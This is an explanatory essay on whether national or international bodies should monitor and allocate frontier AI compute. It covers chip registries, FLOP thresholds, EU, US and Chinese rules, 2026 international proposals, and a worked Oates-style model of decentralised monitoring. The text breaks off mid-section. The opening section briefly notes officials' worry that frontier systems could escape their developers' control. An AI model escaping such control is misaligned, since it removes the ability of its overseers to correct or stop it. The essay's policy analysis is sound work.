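# Who should monitor and allocate frontier AI compute: international or national bodies?

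## What compute monitoring is and who could run it

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Compute monitoring means finding out who holds those chips, where they are and what large workloads run on them. Governments care about it mainly because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. These systems have so far taken a very large amount of compute to build. Officials worry that they could help people build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, or could escape their developers' control.

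A state can monitor the chips in its own territory. Several states could also set up a common body to do it, or divide the work with one. Monitoring involves at least six jobs with quite different requirements, and people disagree about which arrangement would work best partly because they treat it as a single job.

### How a training run uses compute

A training run turns an untrained neural network into a working model. The network is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Chips run a batch of text through the network, compare its predictions with the text that came next, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They then repeat the process with the next batch. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers place them close together and connect them with fast links, usually in one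 or a few very large data centres.

The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one elementary piece of arithmetic. For the usual kind of language model, a standard approximation gives the total for the main phase of training as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes. In early 2025 leading models trained on around 15 trillion tokens, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. With 400 billion parameters, that comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16,000 of them would finish the run in about 65 days.

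A FLOP threshold is the number of training operations above which a legal duty applies. The run in this example would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ but not the 10²⁶ threshold in a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

### Why governments can act on chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why governments can control AI more easily through compute than through its other ingredients. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects. They argue that governments can detect large-scale compute, measure it and deny access to it, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

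Frontier AI compute is detectable because thousands of chips in one place need a big building, heavy cooling and a great deal of power. Outsiders without legal powers can find data centres, but they often cannot tell which ones do AI work. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) located 9,946 data centres worldwide using only public evidence such as permits, grid records and company pages. Of 451 promising candidates for AI use, 181 had site-level evidence of AI hardware or purpose-built AI infrastructure. The team had to infer AI use at the rest from features like power capacity and liquid cooling.

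Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can keep a chip from somebody, but this is less true of chips in bulk. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the compute smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would give the same capacity). The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Epoch AI based the range on two estimates that overlap substantially, one from tracing chips as they left legitimate supply chains and the other from estimating the size of the resale market inside China.

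Compute is quantifiable because anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran can calculate the maximum number of operations they performed. It is also easy to report, as Sastry and colleagues note. They say it is easy to verify too, but verification depends on access to the operator's records, which the operator may have reasons to withhold from a foreign government.

The supply chain is the strongest of the four properties because it is so concentrated that a monitor can start counting chips at a handful of factories. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute.

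### The steps of monitoring

The first step in monitoring compute is a chip registry, which records each advanced chip, its owner and its location, and which the owner updates on resale. The second is to require operators to declare large data centres. A registry has to track chips across borders to be of much use. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Finding it requires comparing both countries' records, because either set might look normal alone.

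Third, developers report training runs above a FLOP threshold. Fourth, somebody checks those reports by establishing what a given workload is. The most detailed proposal for this step, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), would give the task to compute providers, the firms that own data centres and rent out capacity, much as governments already make banks check their customers' identities and airlines keep passenger records. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could probably use its billing data and basic technical data on hardware use to tell large-scale training from the everyday running of a model, and to estimate how much compute the job consumed, without reading the customer's code. It could not tell what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

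Many frontier developers own their data centres or have close ties to the firms that do, so a provider monitoring compute use would sometimes be checking itself. Heim and colleagues want internal use to count like any other. A developer might also split its work among several providers, each of which would see only part of it. If the providers were in different countries, no single regulator would see the total unless the regulators pooled their records.

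In the fifth step, inspectors visit a site, count the chips against the declaration and compare the logs with the operator's reports. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither the US order nor the EU's act had a practical way to do random spot checks. The last step is to respond to a breach with fines, court orders or cutting off the offender's access to compute.

The third step has lost some of its value since legislators first wrote thresholds into law. A threshold on training compute works if that compute predicts what the model can do. Caputo argued in early 2025 that this link was weakening because developers were getting large gains from "reasoning", in which a trained model works through a problem at length before it answers. Reasoning uses compute each time the model runs but adds nothing to its training total. He also reported that gains from ordinary pretraining were stalling,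 which others disputed at the time, but his point about thresholds does not depend on that claim.

Reinforcement learning causes a related problem. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. A cumulative count of training compute ought to include this work, but much of it consists of running the model, so from outside it can look like ordinary use. Model size has also become a poorer guide to capability. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) accordingly estimates developers' compute for research, training and inference (running finished models). To keep up, a monitor would probably have to do something similar, tracking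 the total compute each developer controls as well as the size of each run.

### Monitoring, allocation and the levels of government

Compute monitoring produces information, while compute allocation determines how much compute a country, company or project may have or use. Sastry and colleagues treat the two separately, and under allocation they discuss measures such as redistributing AI development among countries, changing the overall pace of progress, and a joint international AI project. A government could accept inspectors who count its chips and still refuse outside limits on how many it may own.

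In practice, one measure often both monitors and allocates compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a US rule of November 2026 that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre giving Chinese companies more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. At the rate used above, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The licence requirement allocates compute, and the rule also provides monitoring by treating a data centre as potentially in violation if its operator will not answer questions about its customers.

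Either function can be performed at more than one level. A national regulator is an authority of one state and acts under its law. An international body is an organisation set up by several states that acts with their consent. It becomes supranational if it can bind its members, or act inside them, without asking for their consent each time. The European Commission comes fairly close, since it can itself decide that an AI model falls under the EU's strictest duties. In layered monitoring, national regulators do the daily work and an international body checks them.

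The choice between national and international bodies is therefore best made separately for each step. The table gives one plausible national version and one plausible international version of each step.

| Step | With a national regulator | With an international body |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Customs or a ministry logs sales and resales at home | One registry follows each chip across borders |
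| Declaring data centres | Operators file with their own government | Governments or operators file with a common office |
| Reporting training runs | Developers report to the authority where they are based | The body adds up runs that span several countries |
| Checking workloads | The regulator demands usage records from providers | The body's technicians test the records themselves |
| Inspecting sites | Domestic inspectors enter under domestic law | Foreign inspectors enter under a treaty |
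| Acting on a breach | Fines, court orders, loss of access to compute | A finding that member states then act on |

Mixed arrangements are easy to imagine. States might share a registry, for instance, and keep inspection and punishment entirely to themselves.

### Where the compute is

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out that a government can more easily enforce its AI rules on data centres inside its own borders, but very few countries host much compute. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 dataset study, put the US share of AI supercomputer performance at around 75% in March of that year and China's at around 15%. Xie and colleagues, who count electrical capacity, put the US share at 67% in 2024,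 with Texas and Virginia alone holding more than a quarter of the world total.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that the European Union has less than 5%, and that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation. The Chinese figures are the least reliable. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because coverage is thin and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

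Counting countries instead of chips makes compute look more widely spread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a census of public cloud services by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which found that 39 countries hosted cloud regions (clusters of data centres that a provider sells as one location) and 30 of them offered the graphics chips that AI uses. China and the United States had 49 such regions and all other countries had 52. An Oxford Internet Institute count, quoted by Deloitte, finds 34 countries with any public AI compute and 24 with enough for training. Those 24 have something to inspect, though most have little. These censuses record whether a type of chip is available at a site, but not how many chips are there, a limitation that the OECD's *The geography of AI compute* notes in its own version of the method. They also miss private clusters, where much frontier training happens.

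Ownership of compute is about as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, finds that US companies operate 48% of them by investment value. If that proportion held for compute, which is a rough assumption, US law could reach about 85% of the world's total through either the data centre's location or its operator. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly a fifth of their compute in other countries, where a Chinese regulator could not enter data centres on its own authority.

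A few national regulators could cover most of the world's AI compute, and those of the United States and China could together cover about four-fifths. This weakens the common argument that only a global body could reach enough of the chips, but it gives neither government a reason to believe the other's reports. The compute outside the two countries is also substantial. Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and the remaining 18% is about 3 million, nearly two hundred times the 16,000 chips in the training run worked out earlier. Those chips are spread across many sites and owners, so few groups outside the two countries could assemble a frontier run today, even though enough hardware exists there.

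New construction could also change countries' shares of compute quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the returns on a data centre in ten countries and found that one extra year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth. According to Stanford HAI, world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 70% of the compute in place at the end of any year is less than a year old, so even a registry that started late and recorded only new chips would cover about 70% of the world's capacity after its first year.

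## How monitoring is divided today and what governments propose

At the end of 2026, most of the monitoring powers that governments held applied to AI models, and compute served mainly as a threshold for determining which models the law covered. Only the European Union had a supranational body that could enforce such powers. In the United States, the federal government and individual states held them, and in China, the central government and its local branches did.

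### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides supervision between models and the products built on them. Article 88 gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots. The Commission does this through its AI Office. The member states' market surveillance authorities, which work like product safety inspectors, supervise most AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. If a national authority investigating a high-risk system cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant.

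A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP or it becomes known that it will, so in principle the Commission can hear about a large run before it finishes. The Act then presumes that the model carries "systemic risk". The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Providers of models in this class must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

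These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and appoint outside experts to do so. It can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent information requests in late August. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the system has hardly been in force long enough to judge.

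The Commission doesn't need a member state's consent each time it uses these powers, and the chips don't have to be in Europe. It has authority over a model trained in Texas if the developer wants to sell it to Europeans, so the EU's small share of world compute is less of a handicap than it looks. But this authority doesn't cover a model that a company trains abroad and uses only in its own laboratories there, because the company has put nothing on the European market.

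The AI Office learns about compute only from developers' technical documentation, which must include the resources used in training, such as the number of operations, as well as the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models give the Office no right to enter a data centre and count chips. The EU's closest equivalent to a declaration of data centres is in its energy law, which requires operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power to report their location, size and electricity use to a European database. An eight-chip H100 server draws around 10 kilowatts, so the threshold is roughly 400 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. But the reports do not list chips, and data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

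### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for compulsory reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at their theoretical maximum. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal testing of models now depends on voluntary agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary agreements. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, writes that this voluntary testing has become so routine that the laboratories cite it as evidence of responsible development.

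The United States has no general licensing system for AI models, but its government can still cut off access to one worldwide. In an opinion piece arguing for a UN role, Accascina reports that an export-control suspension in the summer of 2026 took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the Department of Commerce authorised its release to roughly a hundred American institutions. He attributes both decisions to the White House and reports that European officials complained publicly about depending on choices made in Washington.

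In September 2026 Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed an agreement at the White House. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as mainly about self-regulation, and Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* calls it a voluntary code of conduct. According to the Associated Press, the signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor appointed by the company may learn a lot about its compute, but a voluntary code gives the government no right to see the findings.

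In the United States, the binding duties to report come from US states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, publish how they use third parties to assess their risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The law does not require outside audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

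California's rule covers the internal use of models, which the EU's rules on models for sale could miss. But the state uses the FLOP threshold to decide who must report, and does not require ongoing reports on chips or training runs. It is also unclear how long states will keep these powers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

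The US government's strongest legal control over compute applies outside its own territory. Its export controls still apply to chips after they leave the country, so even a foreign company that runs a data centre in a third country can break US law by hosting restricted chips, according to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq. The civil penalty can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison. The advisory recommends that operators find out which chips they host, who owns them, who has access and for what purpose. A compute monitor would need much the same information, and operators now have a reason to collect it for the US government even if their own government has never asked for it.

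Three bills would extend this system. The AI Overwatch Act would write the controls on advanced chips into statute. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department's export-control bureau to require a way to track the location of exported chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to copy US controls on chipmaking equipment or face controls that apply in their territory. As of the 2026 Mondaq advisory, all three had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee and companion versions were in the Senate's annual defence authorisation bill, but none was law.

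Location tracking can work without a satellite receiver. A server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That would often show that the chip is not in China, but not which building it is in. The information would go to the exporting country, and the state where the chip is installed might never receive it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions.

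### China

Chinese authorities have broad legal powers to demand information. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion. During an inspection, it must explain the source, amount and labelling of its training data and how the algorithm works. The measures do not cover models that the developer has not offered to the public in China, such as a frontier system still in the laboratory. The state's security laws are broader. The Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data for an investigation, and the National Intelligence Law requires them to support intelligence work.

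China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and its provincial branches license the companies that sell data centre services, and planners review the energy use of large projects. In May 2025 the ministry published a plan to give public computing resources standard identifiers and connect them nationwide by 2028, so that customers can buy spare capacity anywhere in the country. If the plan works, the ministry will also have something close to a register of the compute in the scheme.

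None of these rules depends on a FLOP threshold, and the government's powers are so general that it may not need one. Chinese officials could probably find out what a particular cluster is doing, but other governments cannot tell whether they have tried or what they learned. The Data Security Law also forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. An international inspectorate would not quite be either of these, but its staff would certainly need Beijing's agreement to examine a data centre's logs.

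### The proposals for international oversight

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on the most advanced AI models. According to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined. They included the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and Spain, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had joined, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

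In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published in English by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

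The third request matters most here, but it is loosely worded. The leaders do not mention chips, data centres or training compute. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, which an institution would determine by testing the model. It could try to do this without knowing where any chips are, but it would then depend on developers to submit every model that needed testing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement is not binding, sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency.

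The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. The signatories therefore have less than about 18% of the world's AI compute, which is the share outside the United States and China. An institution they set up among themselves would have little to inspect. Stubb seems to have had the absent governments in mind when he discussed the institution's form. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which draws on Politico's reporting, he personally prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within the UN, but wants to keep the options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN connection. Støre would like the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency to take up the subject, since they are more focused than the UN.

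France produced its own text, the Paris Call, on 9 November. The governments, developers and researchers who signed it committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, a public repository for results that are not sensitive, and better early warning of serious incidents. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build in ways to shut them down. The US Treasury Secretary and the leaders of Britain, Canada and Japan attended the meeting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French communiqué specifies neither a timetable nor penalties. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured closer technical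 exchange but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted it "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also help countries put these into practice.

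The UN proposal would leave most of the work with national governments and add common methods and some independent oversight, the details of which are still open. Mediafax reports that the summit sought principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said the framework should help each country develop its own ways of assessing and managing risk. To illustrate how far apart countries are, he said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Guterres also spoke of strengthening national approaches without assuming that one model fits everyone, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

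Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will inherit the proposal. In September one candidate for the post called for AI regulation akin to that of nuclear weapons, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Rafael Grossi, another candidate, who has led the IAEA, is sceptical of the comparison. At a debate between the candidates in July, he said that the "diffuse way in which models are developed" makes an IAEA for AI difficult and that he would prefer a collaborative platform for working out rules of behaviour, according to Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race*. Grossi has a point about software, which developers can write almost anywhere, but an inspectorate that dealt only with hardware would oversee a far less scattered industry.

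The United States and China, which have most of the compute, have chosen to talk to each other directly. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. Chinese officials call it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Such a channel lets either government warn the other or ask about something alarming, but gives neither a right to check the answer, so it falls well short of monitoring. Still, any arrangement to verify compute in both countries would probably have to start in talks like these.

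China has shown more interest than the United States in formal global institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI and coordinate rules, and did not offer to open Chinese data centres to inspection.

### The case for national control

The US government has made the strongest public statements in favour of keeping control national. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He contrasted bureaucratic management with the freedom and sovereignty of nations. That February, the United States and Britain had declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit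 in Paris that 61 countries, including China, did sign. Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, but not if governments stopped innovators from taking risks, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. He asked for rules that would encourage the technology, and said the United States intended to keep its lead and was willing to work with other countries.

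Vance's complaint is about strict regulation, which a national government can also impose. Counting chips doesn't by itself slow developers down. Kratsios's objection is more relevant to an international monitor, because it concerns who has authority and would apply even if the rules were light. Chinese officials also appeal to sovereignty. Under their 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, states and companies should respect the sovereignty of the countries they supply with AI and obey those countries' laws.

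Governments also want to protect their security secrets. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has helped to test whether Anthropic's models give away dangerous nuclear knowledge. Testers need classified information to recognise a dangerous answer, and the United States could not readily share it with an inspectorate that employs foreign nationals. Even within the EU, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the treaties, and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's monitor, the only supranational one, therefore has no authority over those uses. The secrecy argument against international monitoring is strongest for military sites and for tests of what a model can do, and weaker for commercial data centres, whose owners often announce their size to investors.

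Speed also favours national control, at least so far. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not use its enforcement powers over models until more than five years later. California's legislature took up its frontier AI bill in early 2025, and the law was in force within about a year. The White House suspended Anthropic's model and began to release it again in two weeks. However, these examples mix the time needed to pass a law with the time needed to use one, and the AI Office may act quickly now that it has its powers. A national executive that can act in days can also make mistakes that quickly, affecting users in other countries who had no part in the decision.

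The democratic argument for national monitoring is that voters can remove a government that monitors badly or abuses what it learns, but have no comparable power over an international official. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados made a related argument at the summit she co-hosted, saying that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power in AI.

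But Mottley also complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. People in Barbados, unlike American voters, cannot hold the US president to account for how closely the government watches data centres in Virginia. Asked whether her government should have an "off button" to cut access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of sale. In a video message to the same summit, President Macron said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call in return for access to markets. Such conditions keep control in national hands and need no foreign inspectors. But they work best for a large market like the EU, whose customers a developer would be reluctant to lose, and less well for Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people.

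## The decentralisation theorem applied to monitoring

Governments that want to keep AI oversight national mostly appeal to sovereignty, secrecy and accountability to voters. They can also use an argument from public economics, which holds under fairly exact conditions. The economist Wallace Oates published it in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). He wrote mainly about public services within one country, but in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (2002) he extended the same reasoning to regulatory powers.

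### Oates's theorem and its assumptions

A public good, such as street lighting, benefits everybody in an area once someone supplies it. Suppose a public good costs the same whichever level of government supplies it and benefits only the people in the district that has it. According to Oates's decentralisation theorem, it is then at least as efficient for each district to supply the amount that suits its own residents as for a central government to supply any single amount everywhere. *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates 1999) attributes this to local governments' ability to fit their services to local tastes and circumstances.

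For compute, the districts are countries and the public good is monitoring. The amount of monitoring could be measured by the share of large data centres that inspectors visit each year, or by the size of the smallest training run that developers must report. Countries could reasonably want different amounts. A government that fears AI-assisted attacks would want more monitoring than one that mainly worries about losing a young data centre industry.

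The gain from national choice comes from differences in how much monitoring countries want. Wallis and Oates (1988), in *Decentralization in the Public Sector*, attribute the gain to tailoring services to smaller, more homogeneous groups. If every country wanted the same amount of monitoring, a world rule requiring that amount would do just as well as national choice.

The theorem also assumes no spillovers, which are costs or benefits that one country's choices bring to people in another. If a thorough inspection in one country prevents a cyberattack on its neighbours, the neighbours benefit but don't vote there. A government that serves only its own residents will ignore that benefit and inspect too little.

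Equal costs matter because a central body might do the same work more cheaply, for example by keeping one chip registry instead of fifty, and the saving could outweigh the loss from ignoring local differences. Finally, the central policy has to be uniform, because a central body that could vary the amount of monitoring by country could copy what each country would have chosen for itself.

Oates also assumes that each government picks the amount that is best for its residents, but a ministry whose main task is to attract data centres might not do so.

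The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people reveal what they want from local government by moving to the places that offer it. If there are enough places and moving is free, competition for residents pushes each one to supply its services efficiently. Firms can move too, and AI developers can do so more easily than most because they can rent compute abroad without relocating their staff. But a developer that moves to avoid inspection leaves much of the risk with people who had no say in the move, and Tiebout's model assumes there are no such spillovers. Boadway and Tremblay (2010) find the model far from compelling even as a guide to designing a federation. Breton, in *An Introduction to Decentralization Failure*, points out that people live under several levels of government at once, so someone who dislikes only one of them will usually stay put. He prefers a mechanism that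 does not require anyone to move, in which voters judge their own government by comparing it with others. That would help with compute monitoring only if governments published enough about their inspections for voters to compare them.

Competition between governments might also weaken regulation, as each one relaxes its rules to attract business. Oates is not convinced that this happens much. He cites studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the US states. None of the studies found a drop in spending on pollution control or in environmental quality. The comparison slightly favours decentralisation, because the states still had to meet federal minimum standards and no such standards exist for compute monitoring.

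### A two-country example

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, put Oates's argument into a small model with two districts. Simpson (2020), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, a set of seminar slides on their paper, derives the main formulas. With countries in place of districts, country i gets a benefit from monitoring of

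m_i × [(1 − k) ln g_i + k ln g_j]

where g_i is the amount of monitoring at home, g_j is the amount in the other country, and m_i is how much country i values monitoring. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The spillover, k, runs from 0 to ½ and can be read as the share of a country's concern that falls on the other country's monitoring. At k = 0 a country cares only about monitoring at home, and at k = ½ it cares equally about both. Each unit of monitoring costs p.

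A country left to itself adds monitoring until the last unit is worth only what it costs. The last unit is worth m_i(1 − k)/g_i to country i, so it chooses

g_i = m_i(1 − k)/p

That unit is also worth m_j k/g_i to the other country, which country i ignores. It therefore monitors too little whenever k is above zero, and the shortfall grows with k. A central body that must set one level for both countries does best with

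g = (m_1 + m_2)/(2p)

This level doesn't depend on k, because a uniform rule moves monitoring up or down in both countries together.

An invented example shows where the balance tips. Let country 1 value monitoring at 3 and country 2 at 1, and let p = 1. The total benefit to both countries, less the cost, is

W = (3 − 2k) ln g_1 + (1 + 2k) ln g_2 − g_1 − g_2

The first coefficient is the value of monitoring in country 1 to country 1, 3(1 − k), plus its value to country 2, k. With k = 0.1, the countries choose levels of 2.7 and 0.9, and W is 2.8 × 0.993 + 1.2 × (−0.105) − 3.6, or about −0.95. The uniform level is 2, which gives a W of 4 × 0.693 − 4, or about −1.23. Only the difference between the totals matters, not their signs, and national choice gives the higher total.

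With k = 0.3, the countries choose only 2.1 and 0.7, and W falls to 2.4 × 0.742 + 1.6 × (−0.357) − 2.8, or about −1.59. The uniform rule still gives −1.23, so it wins. In general, national choice gives

W = (3 − 2k) ln 3 + 4 ln(1 − k) − 4(1 − k)

which falls as k rises and equals the uniform rule's total at k ≈ 0.197. National choice is better below a spillover of about 0.20 and the uniform rule is better above it.

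The figure of 0.20 depends on the logarithms and on there being two countries, so it isn't a test for real policy, and the size of k for AI is an empirical question. But the example does show that, contrary to a common intuition, a common rule doesn't become steadily harder to justify as countries disagree more. The turning point is about 0.15 when the two values are 2.5 and 1.5, 0.20 when they are 3 and 1, and still only about 0.20 when they are 3.5 and 0.5. Wider disagreement makes a uniform rule fit worse, but it also means that the less concerned country hardly monitors at all, which matters a great deal to its neighbour. An AI-exporting state with little interest in safety would therefore strengthen both the case against a uniform rule and the case for one.

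### Whether a central body has to be uniform

A central body that knows both countries' values and can set a different level for each would choose 3 − 2k for country 1 and 1 + 2k for country 2. At k = 0.2, these levels are 2.6 and 1.4, whereas the countries would have chosen 2.4 and 0.8. Such a body could never do worse than national choice, because it could always set the levels the countries would have chosen, as it would at k = 0. Within the model, the case for national control depends entirely on the central body being unable or unwilling to vary its policy. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, notes that the theorem implicitly assumes a central body that doesn't respond to differences in what people want.

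Oates gives two reasons to expect this. A central agency struggles to know what people in each place want and what level of provision would be efficient there. Even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to give some places more than others.

Both reasons carry over to compute to some extent. An international body can count a country's chips more easily than it can learn how much monitoring the country's people would want. It would have to ask their government about that, and the government could understate its concern to get lighter inspection. The pressure for equal treatment is probably stronger between states than within them, since governments are quick to object if inspectors visit them more often than they visit a rival.

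Breton objects that Oates makes the uniformity assumption true by definition, by counting a central government that varies its services as a decentralised one. He gives examples of central governments that do vary them. Canada's federal government pursues different fishing policies on its Atlantic and Pacific coasts. The Canada Health Act sets some common standards for the provinces' health programmes and leaves other matters to the provinces. France sends out prefects who can adapt national policy to local conditions. Breton also observes that people sometimes want uniformity, as with the right to a passport.

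The last point may matter a lot for monitoring. A government might accept inspections because its rivals have to accept the same ones, and it would then see equal treatment as a benefit. Treating countries equally also leaves room for some tailoring. In the EU, for example, the FLOP threshold is the same everywhere, but the Commission can still single out particular models.

### Bargaining among representatives

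Besley and Coate agree that uniformity is a weak basis for the case for decentralisation, and they base theirs on political decision-making instead. In their model, the central authority can provide different levels of service in each district, but a legislature of elected representatives chooses those levels and all districts share the cost. The shared cost creates a conflict of interest, because each district can have its preferred services partly at the others' expense.

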